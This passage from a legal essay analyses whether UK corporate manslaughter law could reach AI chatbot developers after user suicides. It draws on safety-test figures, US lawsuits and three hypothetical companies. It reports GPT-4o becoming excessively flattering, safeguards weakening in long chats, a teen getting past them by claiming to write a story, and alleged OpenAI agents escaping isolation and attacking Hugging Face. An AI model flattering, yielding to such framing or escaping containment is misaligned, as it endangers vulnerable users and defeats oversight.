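| Taking over a difficult real conversation partway through | 36% | 70% |

The first row alone makes the older model look nearly perfect. The third test was deliberately hard, because a model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, including its mistakes. The 36% therefore does not mean that almost two-thirds of suicidal users received a bad reply from Opus 4.1. Failures could also range from leaving out a helpline to describing a suicide method, so a jury would want to see the actual replies.

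OpenAI published comparable figures in October 2025. An updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. English courts have long been wary of treating such an improvement as proof that the earlier version was defective. In *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869), Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that a company had been foolish before just "because the world gets wiser as it gets older". A prosecutor could use the later result to show that a better model was possible by October, but would need other evidence that it was possible when OpenAI released the earlier one.

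The clinicians who graded OpenAI's models agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. It is hard to call a reply a gross failure when qualified people disagree about whether it was acceptable. Jurors would more easily reach that conclusion about a reply that every clinician judged unacceptable.

### From a test score to a number of people

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was around 1.2 million people a week. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimate could change.

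Given this figure, OpenAI could not plausibly treat suicidal users after October 2025 as an unusual case that it had no reason to test for. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, since any service used by a tenth of humanity will have many users in crisis.

Even a perfect test score can leave many people at risk. If a model passes *n* independent tests in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 1%. If the tests were representative and each of those 1.2 million people had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 12,000 bad conversations a week. A small company with 2,000 users might reasonably stop at 300 tests, but the largest developers would find that hard to justify.

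### Why long conversations are harder to test

A small failure rate also builds up over a conversation. If a chatbot fails on a share *f* of its replies, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a chatbot handles 99% of replies properly and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 is about 63%. Real failures are not independent, and they may cluster in a few conversations, which would spare most users but expose some to repeated bad replies.

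OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. Researchers find such failures hard to reproduce. An AI model playing a suicidal user may state its intentions more clearly than a real person would, and a 20-exchange test cannot imitate months of daily chats in which the chatbot remembers personal details. Researchers also cannot ethically wait to see whether a distressed person comes to harm.

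Those difficulties give a company some room for error, but they do not justify relying on single-message tests once its own staff know that those tests miss the problem. The prosecution would want to find out when staff learned this. OpenAI made its statement in August 2025 but said it had learned of the weakness over time, so a jury considering an earlier death would need documents to establish the date.

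### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. The claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Dark Side of AI*. The parents describe their son's death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

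They make three allegations that a British prosecutor would find particularly interesting.

The parents' first allegation is that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat a Google announcement in May 2024, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The *Washington Post* had reported in 2024 that staff felt pressure to finish the tests within a week. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A short testing period would not prove a gross breach, so the prosecution would have to identify a test that OpenAI left out and explain how that test would have exposed the fault.

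They also allege that safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally overruled them. If documents confirmed this, they could help to prove a deliberate decision by senior management. But if the staff wanted the time to test for biological weapons risks, for example, their request would do little to show that anyone had warned Altman about the risk to suicidal teenagers.

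Finally, the parents rely on OpenAI's monitoring data. They say its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. This may be the strongest of the three, because it suggests that OpenAI already had a working detector. The company could correctly answer that an automated score does not mean that a person knew a boy was in danger. But somebody decided what the software should do after flagging a message, and the corporate offence concerns how a company organises its activities.

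OpenAI denies liability. It called the death a tragedy and told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used the chatbot. PolitiFact quotes OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit included only "selective portions" of his chats. LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death* reports that the company pleaded misuse and "unforeseeable use".

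Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are mainly relevant to causation. The referrals to help are directly relevant to breach, because a company that built its chatbot to offer help has done something about the danger. Jurors would then have to consider what else the chatbot told him. A hundred referrals would be a poor safeguard if the chatbot also discussed suicide methods with him, as his parents allege.

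The argument that the use was unforeseeable would depend partly on red-teaming. The family alleges that Adam got past some safeguards by saying he was writing a story. If testers had tried that excuse before launch, the company could hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

### Later cases against OpenAI and Character.AI

In November 2025 OpenAI faced seven more suits, filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that the claims included negligence and involuntary manslaughter. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter.

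The Shamblins cite manslaughter to support a civil claim of negligence per se, which they can bring without a prosecutor. Under that doctrine, breaking a law designed to protect people can help to prove negligence. A finding in their favour would rest on Californian civil law, so it would be of limited use in a British criminal trial.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because its other tests and users' reactions were good. It called this the wrong decision and said it had no launch test specifically for flattery.

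Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) notes that the withdrawal came less than three weeks after Adam's death. He died before OpenAI released the update, so it cannot have contributed. The episode could be much more relevant to later deaths. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* dates 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey's death to 2 June 2025, and Shamblin died that July. By then OpenAI knew that GPT-4o could become dangerously agreeable and still pass the company's usual tests. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the version those two young men used had a related fault.

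In another of the November cases, the widow of a man named Joe alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its self-harm protections, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families. If true, that would be more serious than a missed test, because the company would have known both the danger and the remedy. It might have had a defensible reason, such as the old protections ending conversations too abruptly. Records from the time would be the best evidence of its reasons.

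IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that the Canadian mother who sued in June 2026 alleges ChatGPT failed to intervene over the 18 months before her 24-year-old daughter's death. Missing one message is easier to excuse than missing messages for 18 months, if the company's systems could connect the conversations.

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In a case like hers, the company's servers may hold the only warning that anyone could have acted on. The quality of its monitoring therefore matters more, but whether the company should have read her messages or told her family is a separate question.

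Evidence about one danger may prove little about another. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a suit by the family of a woman with epilepsy. Poor scores on a suicide evaluation would not prove that OpenAI knew its chatbot gave dangerous advice about epilepsy drugs. The family's lawyers would look for tests of the chatbot's medical answers and complaints about its advice on medication.

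Courts have decided little about this. In Megan Garcia's earlier case against Character.AI over the death of her son Sewell, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that its chatbot's output was protected free speech. The judge did not decide whether the company had been negligent, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The documents behind an American complaint are more useful than the complaint itself, which a British jury could not treat as evidence that its allegations were true. In a civil case in California, each side can require the other to hand over relevant records, and some become public. Since February 2026, a San Francisco court has handled several of the cases against OpenAI together. British investigators might learn from those proceedings which documents to ask for.

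### Florida's investigation and California's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation into OpenAI to look at possible criminal charges, then filed a civil case on 1 June 2026 (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). The investigation is connected with a shooting at Florida State University, but OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the attack. In September, Uthmeier sought a temporary ban on developing new models until the company had added safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026).

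An investigation can produce sworn testimony and internal documents, and it gives the company notice of the danger under investigation, but it does not prove that the company did anything wrong. Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that Florida Attorney General Uthmeier wants a new law to punish corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes. His proposal suggests that existing Florida law may not fit these cases well.

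California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cybersecurity failures. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over two and a half days in July. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

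Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services.

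If the same kind of escape by an AI agent later killed someone, those earlier incidents would be clear near misses. In a case about a suicidal chatbot user, they would be relevant mainly to the company's attitude. The prosecution would need to show a closer connection, for example that managers had responded to both dangers by refusing to pay for monitoring.

### Coroners' reports and other warnings

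A coroner in England and Wales who finds a risk of future deaths must by law report it to anyone who may have the power to prevent them. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, the recipient must reply within 56 days. The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply, and may name recipients who do not reply.

A prosecutor can use such a report to prove that the company had been told about the danger. The company's reply can matter as much, because it must set out what the company has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. If the company promised a new safeguard by June and had not started work on it when another user died in December, jurors would have evidence that the company had been warned, had identified a remedy and had missed its own deadline.

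However, a coroner's report does not set the expected standard. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *PFD Report Template* (2026) bars coroners from proposing what action the recipient should take. They can tell a chatbot company that its product may put suicidal users at risk, but not how many tests to run. The report is also the coroner's opinion, so a criminal court would need its own evidence about the earlier death.

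In October 2025 a South London coroner sent one of these reports to Google. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025) describes the death of a 16-year-old boy who had used a Gmail address to join a suicide forum. The coroner found that the forum had probably reinforced his decision to end his life. The report concerned a website, but a report to an AI developer would work the same way.

The coroner had also tried to obtain evidence of Leo's online activity from Google through Ofcom. Google supplied none because it considered that the American company holding the data was outside the jurisdiction and that US law prohibited that company from complying. Police could see his accounts only because his parents supplied what they believed were his passwords. A criminal investigation has better options, because since 2022 an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British authorities seek users'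 messages directly from American providers in serious cases. The agreement is aimed at users' data, and investigators would usually need help from the US authorities to obtain a provider's own test reports and emails.

Repeated warnings count for more than a single warning. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) lists 40 coroners' reports that raised concerns about suicide forums, a particular substance, or both. Any organisation that received several of them would struggle to call the next death unexpected. Because the reports are public, a chatbot developer might also be expected to know about those sent to its competitors.

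Other officials can give notice too. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to The Tribune's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI, other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Outside testers may identify a more specific fault. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the children's media charity Common Sense Media found that promised protections for teenagers were not working. A careful company would try to repeat such a test before disputing it.

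### Would companies stop testing?

If prosecutors can use a company's tests against it, managers may decide that it is safer not to know. For example, a developer might run 200 self-harm tests, find 30 faults and fix 28 before launch. If one of the other two causes a death, the prosecution can produce a document proving that the company knew, which it could not do against a competitor that ran no tests. The developer's lawyers might then advise it to run fewer tests, write vaguer reports or send everything through the legal department, which would make users less safe.

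The objection has some merit, particularly for exploratory tests that no outsider would expect. But ignorance helps a company much less than it seems to, because failing to run an obvious test may itself be the breach. In the example, the developer that found and fixed 28 faults would have a good chance of persuading jurors that it took safety seriously. Its competitor would have to explain why it released a chatbot without checking what it said to suicidal people.

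The threshold for a gross breach also protects companies that test honestly. Knowing about a fault is not a crime, and a company can defend a decision to leave a minor fault unfixed while it deals with a worse one. The judge should make sure jurors see the whole list of faults and how the company ranked them, not just the one that caused the death.

A company that refuses to look for faults in its product may not stay ignorant of them for long, because users complain, journalists and charities run their own tests, and bereaved families find the chats. The company will then learn of the fault when everyone else does, after more people have come to harm.

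Parliament could reduce the remaining disincentive by protecting some safety information, as the law does for air accidents. After a plane crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, the High Court refused to give police the pilot's statements to accident investigators, because disclosure might make people less frank in future. It did release film from the cockpit. Similar protection could cover what AI engineers tell an independent safety investigator, while leaving test results and launch decisions available to prosecutors. Protecting test results too would encourage more testing, but it would shield a company that found a lethal fault and did nothing.

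### What lawyers can keep confidential

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to disclose certain communications, even to a criminal court. **Legal advice privilege** covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. **Litigation privilege** also covers communications with other people, such as experts, if the dominant purpose of the communications is to prepare for legal proceedings that the client reasonably expects.

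Copying a lawyer into an email does not make a test report privileged. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a railway worker died in a collision, and his widow asked to see the board's internal accident report. The board had prepared it partly for its lawyers and partly to prevent more accidents. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. Developers run self-harm evaluations before launch mainly to decide whether a model is safe to release, so the same reasoning should apply to reports of those evaluations.

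English courts also define the client narrowly. Under *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), legal advice privilege does not cover information that ordinary employees send to the company's lawyers unless the company has authorised those employees to seek or receive legal advice on its behalf. An engineer who reports a fault to the legal department probably lacks that authority.

An investigation after a death, however, may be privileged. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that litigation privilege protected interviews and other work from a mining company's internal investigation because the company reasonably expected a criminal prosecution. An AI company that asked its lawyers to investigate after the police contacted it could probably keep the lawyers' interview notes private.

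Even then, privilege protects communications rather than facts. Engineers could still testify about what they saw before the death, and an expert could repeat the tests if the company had kept the old model. If the company kept its best evaluations privileged, it also could not show them to the jury as proof that it had been careful.

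## Three hypothetical chatbot deaths tested against the standard

No AI company has stood trial for corporate manslaughter, so these examples of how the test would work use three imaginary companies, A, B and C. In each hypothetical, an adult in Britain dies by suicide in December 2026 after months of conversations with the company's chatbot. The prosecution can prove the duty of care, senior management's part in the failings, causation and jurisdiction, so the jury has only to decide whether there was a gross breach.

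- **Company A** is a start-up in Leeds with six staff and 40,000 British users. Its companion app, advertised as a friend who is always awake, uses a downloadable model that A runs on rented servers. A has never tested the app's safety, and the app does nothing different when a user is in crisis.
- **Company B** is a large Californian developer. Its red team held 200 long conversations about self-harm with a new model, and the safeguards failed in 12 of them. Managers cancelled the remaining three weeks of tests and launched the model.
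- **Company C** is a London firm whose assistant can search the web. It followed every code that applied to it and its own safety framework, fixed the faults it found, and monitored how people used the product.

A's and B's chatbots do not search the web or let users share what they write, so the OSA does not yet cover them. It covers the web search part of C's service.

### Company A: no tests and no help in a crisis

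No British regulator has told the makers of companion apps how to respond when a user talks about suicide. Jurors would probably base the expected standard on the few precautions that American laws and the larger companies' rules share, such as recognising a suicidal user and giving them details of a crisis service. An expert could add that careful companies check before release that their apps do this. Nobody could expect six people to design a clinical evaluation, but they could have spent two days testing the app by posing as a user in crisis.

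The commercial law firm Stephenson Harwood was already giving similar advice in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), which told chatbot companies to expect more emphasis on risk assessment, content controls, escalation processes and record-keeping. The firm was predicting regulation rather than describing the law of negligence, but A could not easily claim that only the largest developers had heard of such precautions.

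A is the easiest of the three companies to bring within section 3 of HSWA, because it is British and operates the app itself. If the judge accepted that section 3 applies to a chatbot used at home, the prosecution could show that A had never assessed the risks to its users. Jurors considering that failure under section 8(2) would probably call it serious. If the judge ruled that section 3 does not apply, jurors would have no breach of health and safety legislation to consider.

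Section 8(3) adds little. A's habit of releasing updates without checking them is an accepted practice, but it counts under section 8(3)(a) only if HSWA applies. The prosecution would also struggle to find relevant guidance. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) brings together research and a discussion paper on AI companions, but it is not a code, and Ofcom published it on 24 November, only weeks before the death.

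Most of the case would therefore fall under section 8(4). The prosecution would rely on A's advertising, several years of news reports about similar deaths, and the low cost of a crisis message.

A took none of the expected precautions, so jurors would not need to settle how many it should have taken. Sikand and Briggs describe a similar case, in which a 93-year-old care home resident died after staff at Aster Healthcare put her in a boiling hot bath. The company had no bathing policy, had not trained its staff and had not followed guidance on hot water. It pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter and was fined £1.04 million. Like Aster, A had no procedure for a danger that comes with the service it sells. The cases differ in that everyone knows boiling water scalds, and Aster had guidance to follow.

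The prosecution's best argument is that A sold lonely people a companion app but never checked what it would tell a suicidal user. A's best answer is that it relied on the safeguards the model's original developer had built in, and that nobody had complained.

Jurors could reasonably accept that answer if the developer had published good test results and A had left the safeguards alone. Relying on them would still be careless, since a companion character can behave very differently from the underlying model, but it might not be a gross breach. The answer would fail if A had told the model never to break character, or had chosen a version with the safeguards removed. Without evidence that A had even read the developer's documentation, a jury would probably find a gross breach.

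### Company B: from 12 failures to 600 a week

B's red team found a failure rate of 6%. B estimates that its British users have 10,000 long conversations about self-harm each week. If the same rate held for them, the expected number of failures would be

12 ÷ 200 = 0.06

0.06 × 10,000 = 600 a week

The prosecution would show the jury that figure, but the true rate could be quite different. Even if the 200 conversations were a random sample of real ones, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3.5% to 10%, or 350 to 1,000 failures a week.

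Red-team conversations are not a random sample, because testers go looking for trouble. Suppose half of the 200 were deliberately difficult and produced 11 of the 12 failures. The failure rate would be 11% in the difficult half and 1% in the rest. If only one real conversation in ten were as difficult, the overall rate would be

(0.1 × 11%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 2%

That is 200 failures a week. The true figure could also be higher, since the safeguards may weaken further over months of real use.

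The figure also depends on what the team counted as a failure. If nine of the 12 replies left out a helpline and the other three encouraged the user to die, the rate of dangerous replies is 1.5%, or 150 a week. The 600 failures may also involve fewer than 600 people, since one user may have several bad conversations, and most users will survive them.

Even 200 failures a week is more than 10,000 a year. B's managers could not have known the exact number, but they had no good reason to think failures would be rare.

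### How a jury might judge Company B

The standard expected of B depends largely on what it knew. A developer that has found a dangerous fault has to do more than one that acted reasonably and did not find it. The test plan is also evidence of what B's specialists thought necessary, although a company may plan more tests than the law requires.

Comparisons with other developers could help the defence. B's safeguards worked in 94% of its test conversations, a better result than Anthropic or OpenAI published in late 2025 for difficult conversations. But the companies used different tests, and B's team may have counted only the worst replies as failures. Jurors would need to see the 12 conversations before they could draw any conclusion from the comparison.

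Sections 8(2) and 8(3) would probably not help the prosecution, because the OSA does not cover B's chatbot, HSWA may not apply to a service run from California, and no official guidance covers this kind of test.

That leaves section 8(4), under which jurors could consider the red-team report, the cancelled tests and the reasons managers gave for launching. The Sentencing Council says "cost-cutting at the expense of safety" makes corporate manslaughter more serious. Its guideline applies only after a conviction, but jurors are likely to take a similar view of a company that cut tests to save money.

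The prosecution would need to explain what difference the cancelled tests would have made. Another 1,800 conversations with the same failure rate would have narrowed the estimated range for that rate to about 5% to 7%, which would hardly have changed anyone's decision. The cancellation matters much more if B's team would have used those three weeks to find out why the safeguards failed and try to fix them.

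One earlier conviction suggests that B fell far below the standard. Sikand and Briggs list the case of Linley Developments, which knew that a wall was dangerous but kept it because a client wanted it. The wall fell and killed a construction worker. The company pleaded guilty and was fined £200,000. B also knew of a danger and went ahead for a commercial reason. However, the wall threatened everyone beneath it, while most of B's users were never at risk.

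The Goodmayes Hospital case is closer on its facts and less encouraging for a prosecutor. The judge's account, in Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), describes a 22-year-old patient on a closed psychiatric ward who was involved in 18 recorded incidents of self-harm with the same kind of item in less than four months. She had taken it from the communal toilet in at least half of those incidents. Staff could have kept that toilet locked while she was acutely ill, because every patient had one in her own room.

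The trust knew about the problem, and her own clinician had raised concerns. It began a review in February 2015, but the review did not cover whether any such incidents had occurred, and communication about it stopped within a month.

The jury nevertheless acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter and convicted it only under HSWA. The acquittal was unanimous, according to *NHS Trust Acquitted of Corporate Manslaughter* (2025), published by Crown Office Chambers, whose barristers represented the trust.

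B's lawyers would want to argue that if this was not gross, a 6% failure rate in a test cannot be. But one jury's verdict does not bind another, and this one may have depended on causation. The defence had disputed whether the item played more than a minimal part in the patient's death, and the judge said the reason for the verdict could only be "a matter of conjecture". The judge had also refused to stop the manslaughter case, which suggests a jury could properly have convicted on that evidence.

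The prosecution's best argument against B is that its managers knew the safeguards were failing, could estimate how often, and stopped investigating because they wanted to launch. B's best defence is that they made a judgement about a small failure rate in a difficult test. B would ask for the jury direction, reported by Hickman & Rose, that "even very serious errors of judgment" are not enough for manslaughter.

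A jury could reasonably convict or acquit on these facts, and the verdict would probably depend on the launch records. If they show that managers read the 12 conversations, consulted a psychiatrist and limited the length of conversations until they understood the fault, then B weighed the danger and took a precaution. Jurors should probably acquit in that case, even if they think B chose badly. A conviction is much more likely if the only consideration in the records is a competitor's launch date.

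### Company C: careful, and a user still died

C would dispute that it breached its duty at all. Suppose the user never mentioned suicide directly, but said over several weeks that he was tired and that everyone would manage without him. Suppose also that C's detector scored these messages just below the level at which the chatbot offers help.

Jurors could base the expected standard on the Ofcom codes, competitors' practice, C's own framework and what its monitoring had shown. Under section 8(2), C would have a good case that the web search part of its service complied with the OSA, because it followed Ofcom's recommended measures and carried out the required risk assessments. If HSWA also applied, C could show that it had assessed the risks and acted on them.

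The evidence on culture under section 8(3) would mostly favour C, because its records show staff finding faults and managers paying to fix them. Section 8(4) would still allow jurors to examine the user's conversations and ask why the detector missed him.

The prosecution's best argument is that compliance proves little, because a company can follow Ofcom's codes and its own framework and still fail to address a serious danger.

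C's best defence is that it had reasonable safeguards and the law did not require it to prevent every death. At Goodmayes, the judge assessed the trust by "reasonable and not optimal standards of care". The judge accepted that hospital staff cannot stop every patient who is determined to die, at least without restrictions that would greatly hinder recovery. C's staff had never met the user and could not see him between conversations.

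C did not fall far below any plausible standard, and the judge should probably stop the case before the jury has to decide. Jurors could reasonably disagree only if the monitoring were flawed.

Goodmayes is an example of a reporting system that existed but did not work well. Staff were supposed to file a formal report after each incident, but witnesses who checked the records found reports for only 11% to 25% of the incidents that required one. The judge accepted that some of those counts might have set too high a standard for a busy ward, but still called the under-reporting "lamentable". If C's detector missed three-quarters of suicidal users, and managers knew but did nothing, C would look much more like B.

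### What if B had a cheap fix ready?

This is the most important of the four changes worth testing. Suppose B's engineers had written a repair that reduced the failures from 12 to three when they repeated the 200 tests. On the same assumptions, the repair would reduce failures from 600 to 150 a week and prevent 23,400 in its first year.

If the work had cost £20,000 and a week's delay another £2 million in lost revenue, B would have paid about £86 for each failure it prevented. Nobody knows how many such failures end in a death, but if only one in 10,000 did, the repair would have saved about two lives a year for roughly £860,000 each.

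B could reply that the engineers had tuned the repair to conversations they already knew about, so it might work less well for real users, and that it might also have made the chatbot refuse harmless questions. Those would be good reasons to test for another week, but poor reasons to launch without the repair.

The change also makes the case much simpler for jurors. They would only have to decide whether B had a decent reason for leaving the repair out, not how much testing was enough or whether anyone could have made the safeguards work better. If B had none, they would have strong grounds for finding a gross breach.

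### What if every competitor had the same failure rate?

If five well-run developers had all tried to solve the problem and still failed in 6% of similar tests, 6% may have been the best anyone could do. That could help B almost as much as a ready fix would hurt it. At Goodmayes, the judge accepted that the court should not hold the trust to a higher standard than other trusts. The case against the trust was that it had left a serious local problem alone, whereas B's problem would be one that other developers shared.

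But companies with the same failure rate can behave differently. The other five might have delayed their launches, limited long conversations or sent the most worrying ones to trained staff. If B did none of this, it could have fallen far below the standard even with the same model.

B would also have to prove that the comparison is fair. The best evidence would come from an independent expert who ran the same test on all six models as they were at the time.

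If a cheap repair existed and all six companies had ignored it, the shared failure rate would help B much less, though jurors might still hesitate to convict one company for something its whole industry did.

### What if B's red team never ran the test?

The effect is smaller than it first appears. No report would prove that B knew of the fault, and the prosecution could not say that managers had chosen to accept it. It would instead argue that B had launched without checking for faults. That is much the same as its case against A, except that B has far more money and expertise.

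The prosecution would have to prove that a careful developer would have run the test. That should be possible for a model launched in late 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published results from long or difficult conversations a year earlier. It would be much harder for a model launched in 2023.

An expert could then run the test on the version of the model the user had talked to, if B had kept it. This would not be unfair hindsight if the test was obvious at the time, since it would only show what B would have found by running it.

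The change could be decisive for an engineer charged personally with gross negligence manslaughter, who could rely on *Rose* in a way that B could not. But the engineer might lose that protection after many complaints from distressed users. According to the Law Gazette, the optometrist in *Rose* might have been in a different position if the boy had come in with symptoms that would have alerted a competent professional.

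### What if the OSA covered the service?

Suppose that, before the death, ministers had made the planned regulations and required providers of standalone chatbots to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. For B, this would change the legal argument more than the likely verdict. Jurors might have to consider a breach of the OSA, but B's own report would still be the strongest evidence against the company. The regulations might not cover B's most dangerous replies if those were lawful.

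The change matters more for A. A company that has never tested its product has probably not carried out a proper risk assessment, so the prosecution could show that A had broken a specific legal duty instead of relying on the uncertain argument about HSWA. If the regulations exempted small services, however, the prosecution would still need that argument.

If A's user had been a child, regulations under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 might also matter. According to Stephenson Harwood, the Act lets ministers require certain internet services to restrict children's access, for example with age limits, time limits or curfews. If such rules covered companion apps and A had ignored them, jurors would have a clear benchmark for judging how it treated younger users.

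The change would mostly help C, which could then show that it had met its duties across the whole service, not just when the chatbot searched the web.

The regulations may take effect before Ofcom has written a code for chatbots, which could complicate all three cases. If a death occurred in between, section 50 of the OSA would not require the court to consider a code written later, so the jury would have a legal duty to apply but no official guidance on how to meet it. Jurors could still judge a company that had done nothing, like A, but they could not use the duty alone to decide whether 200 test conversations were enough for B.
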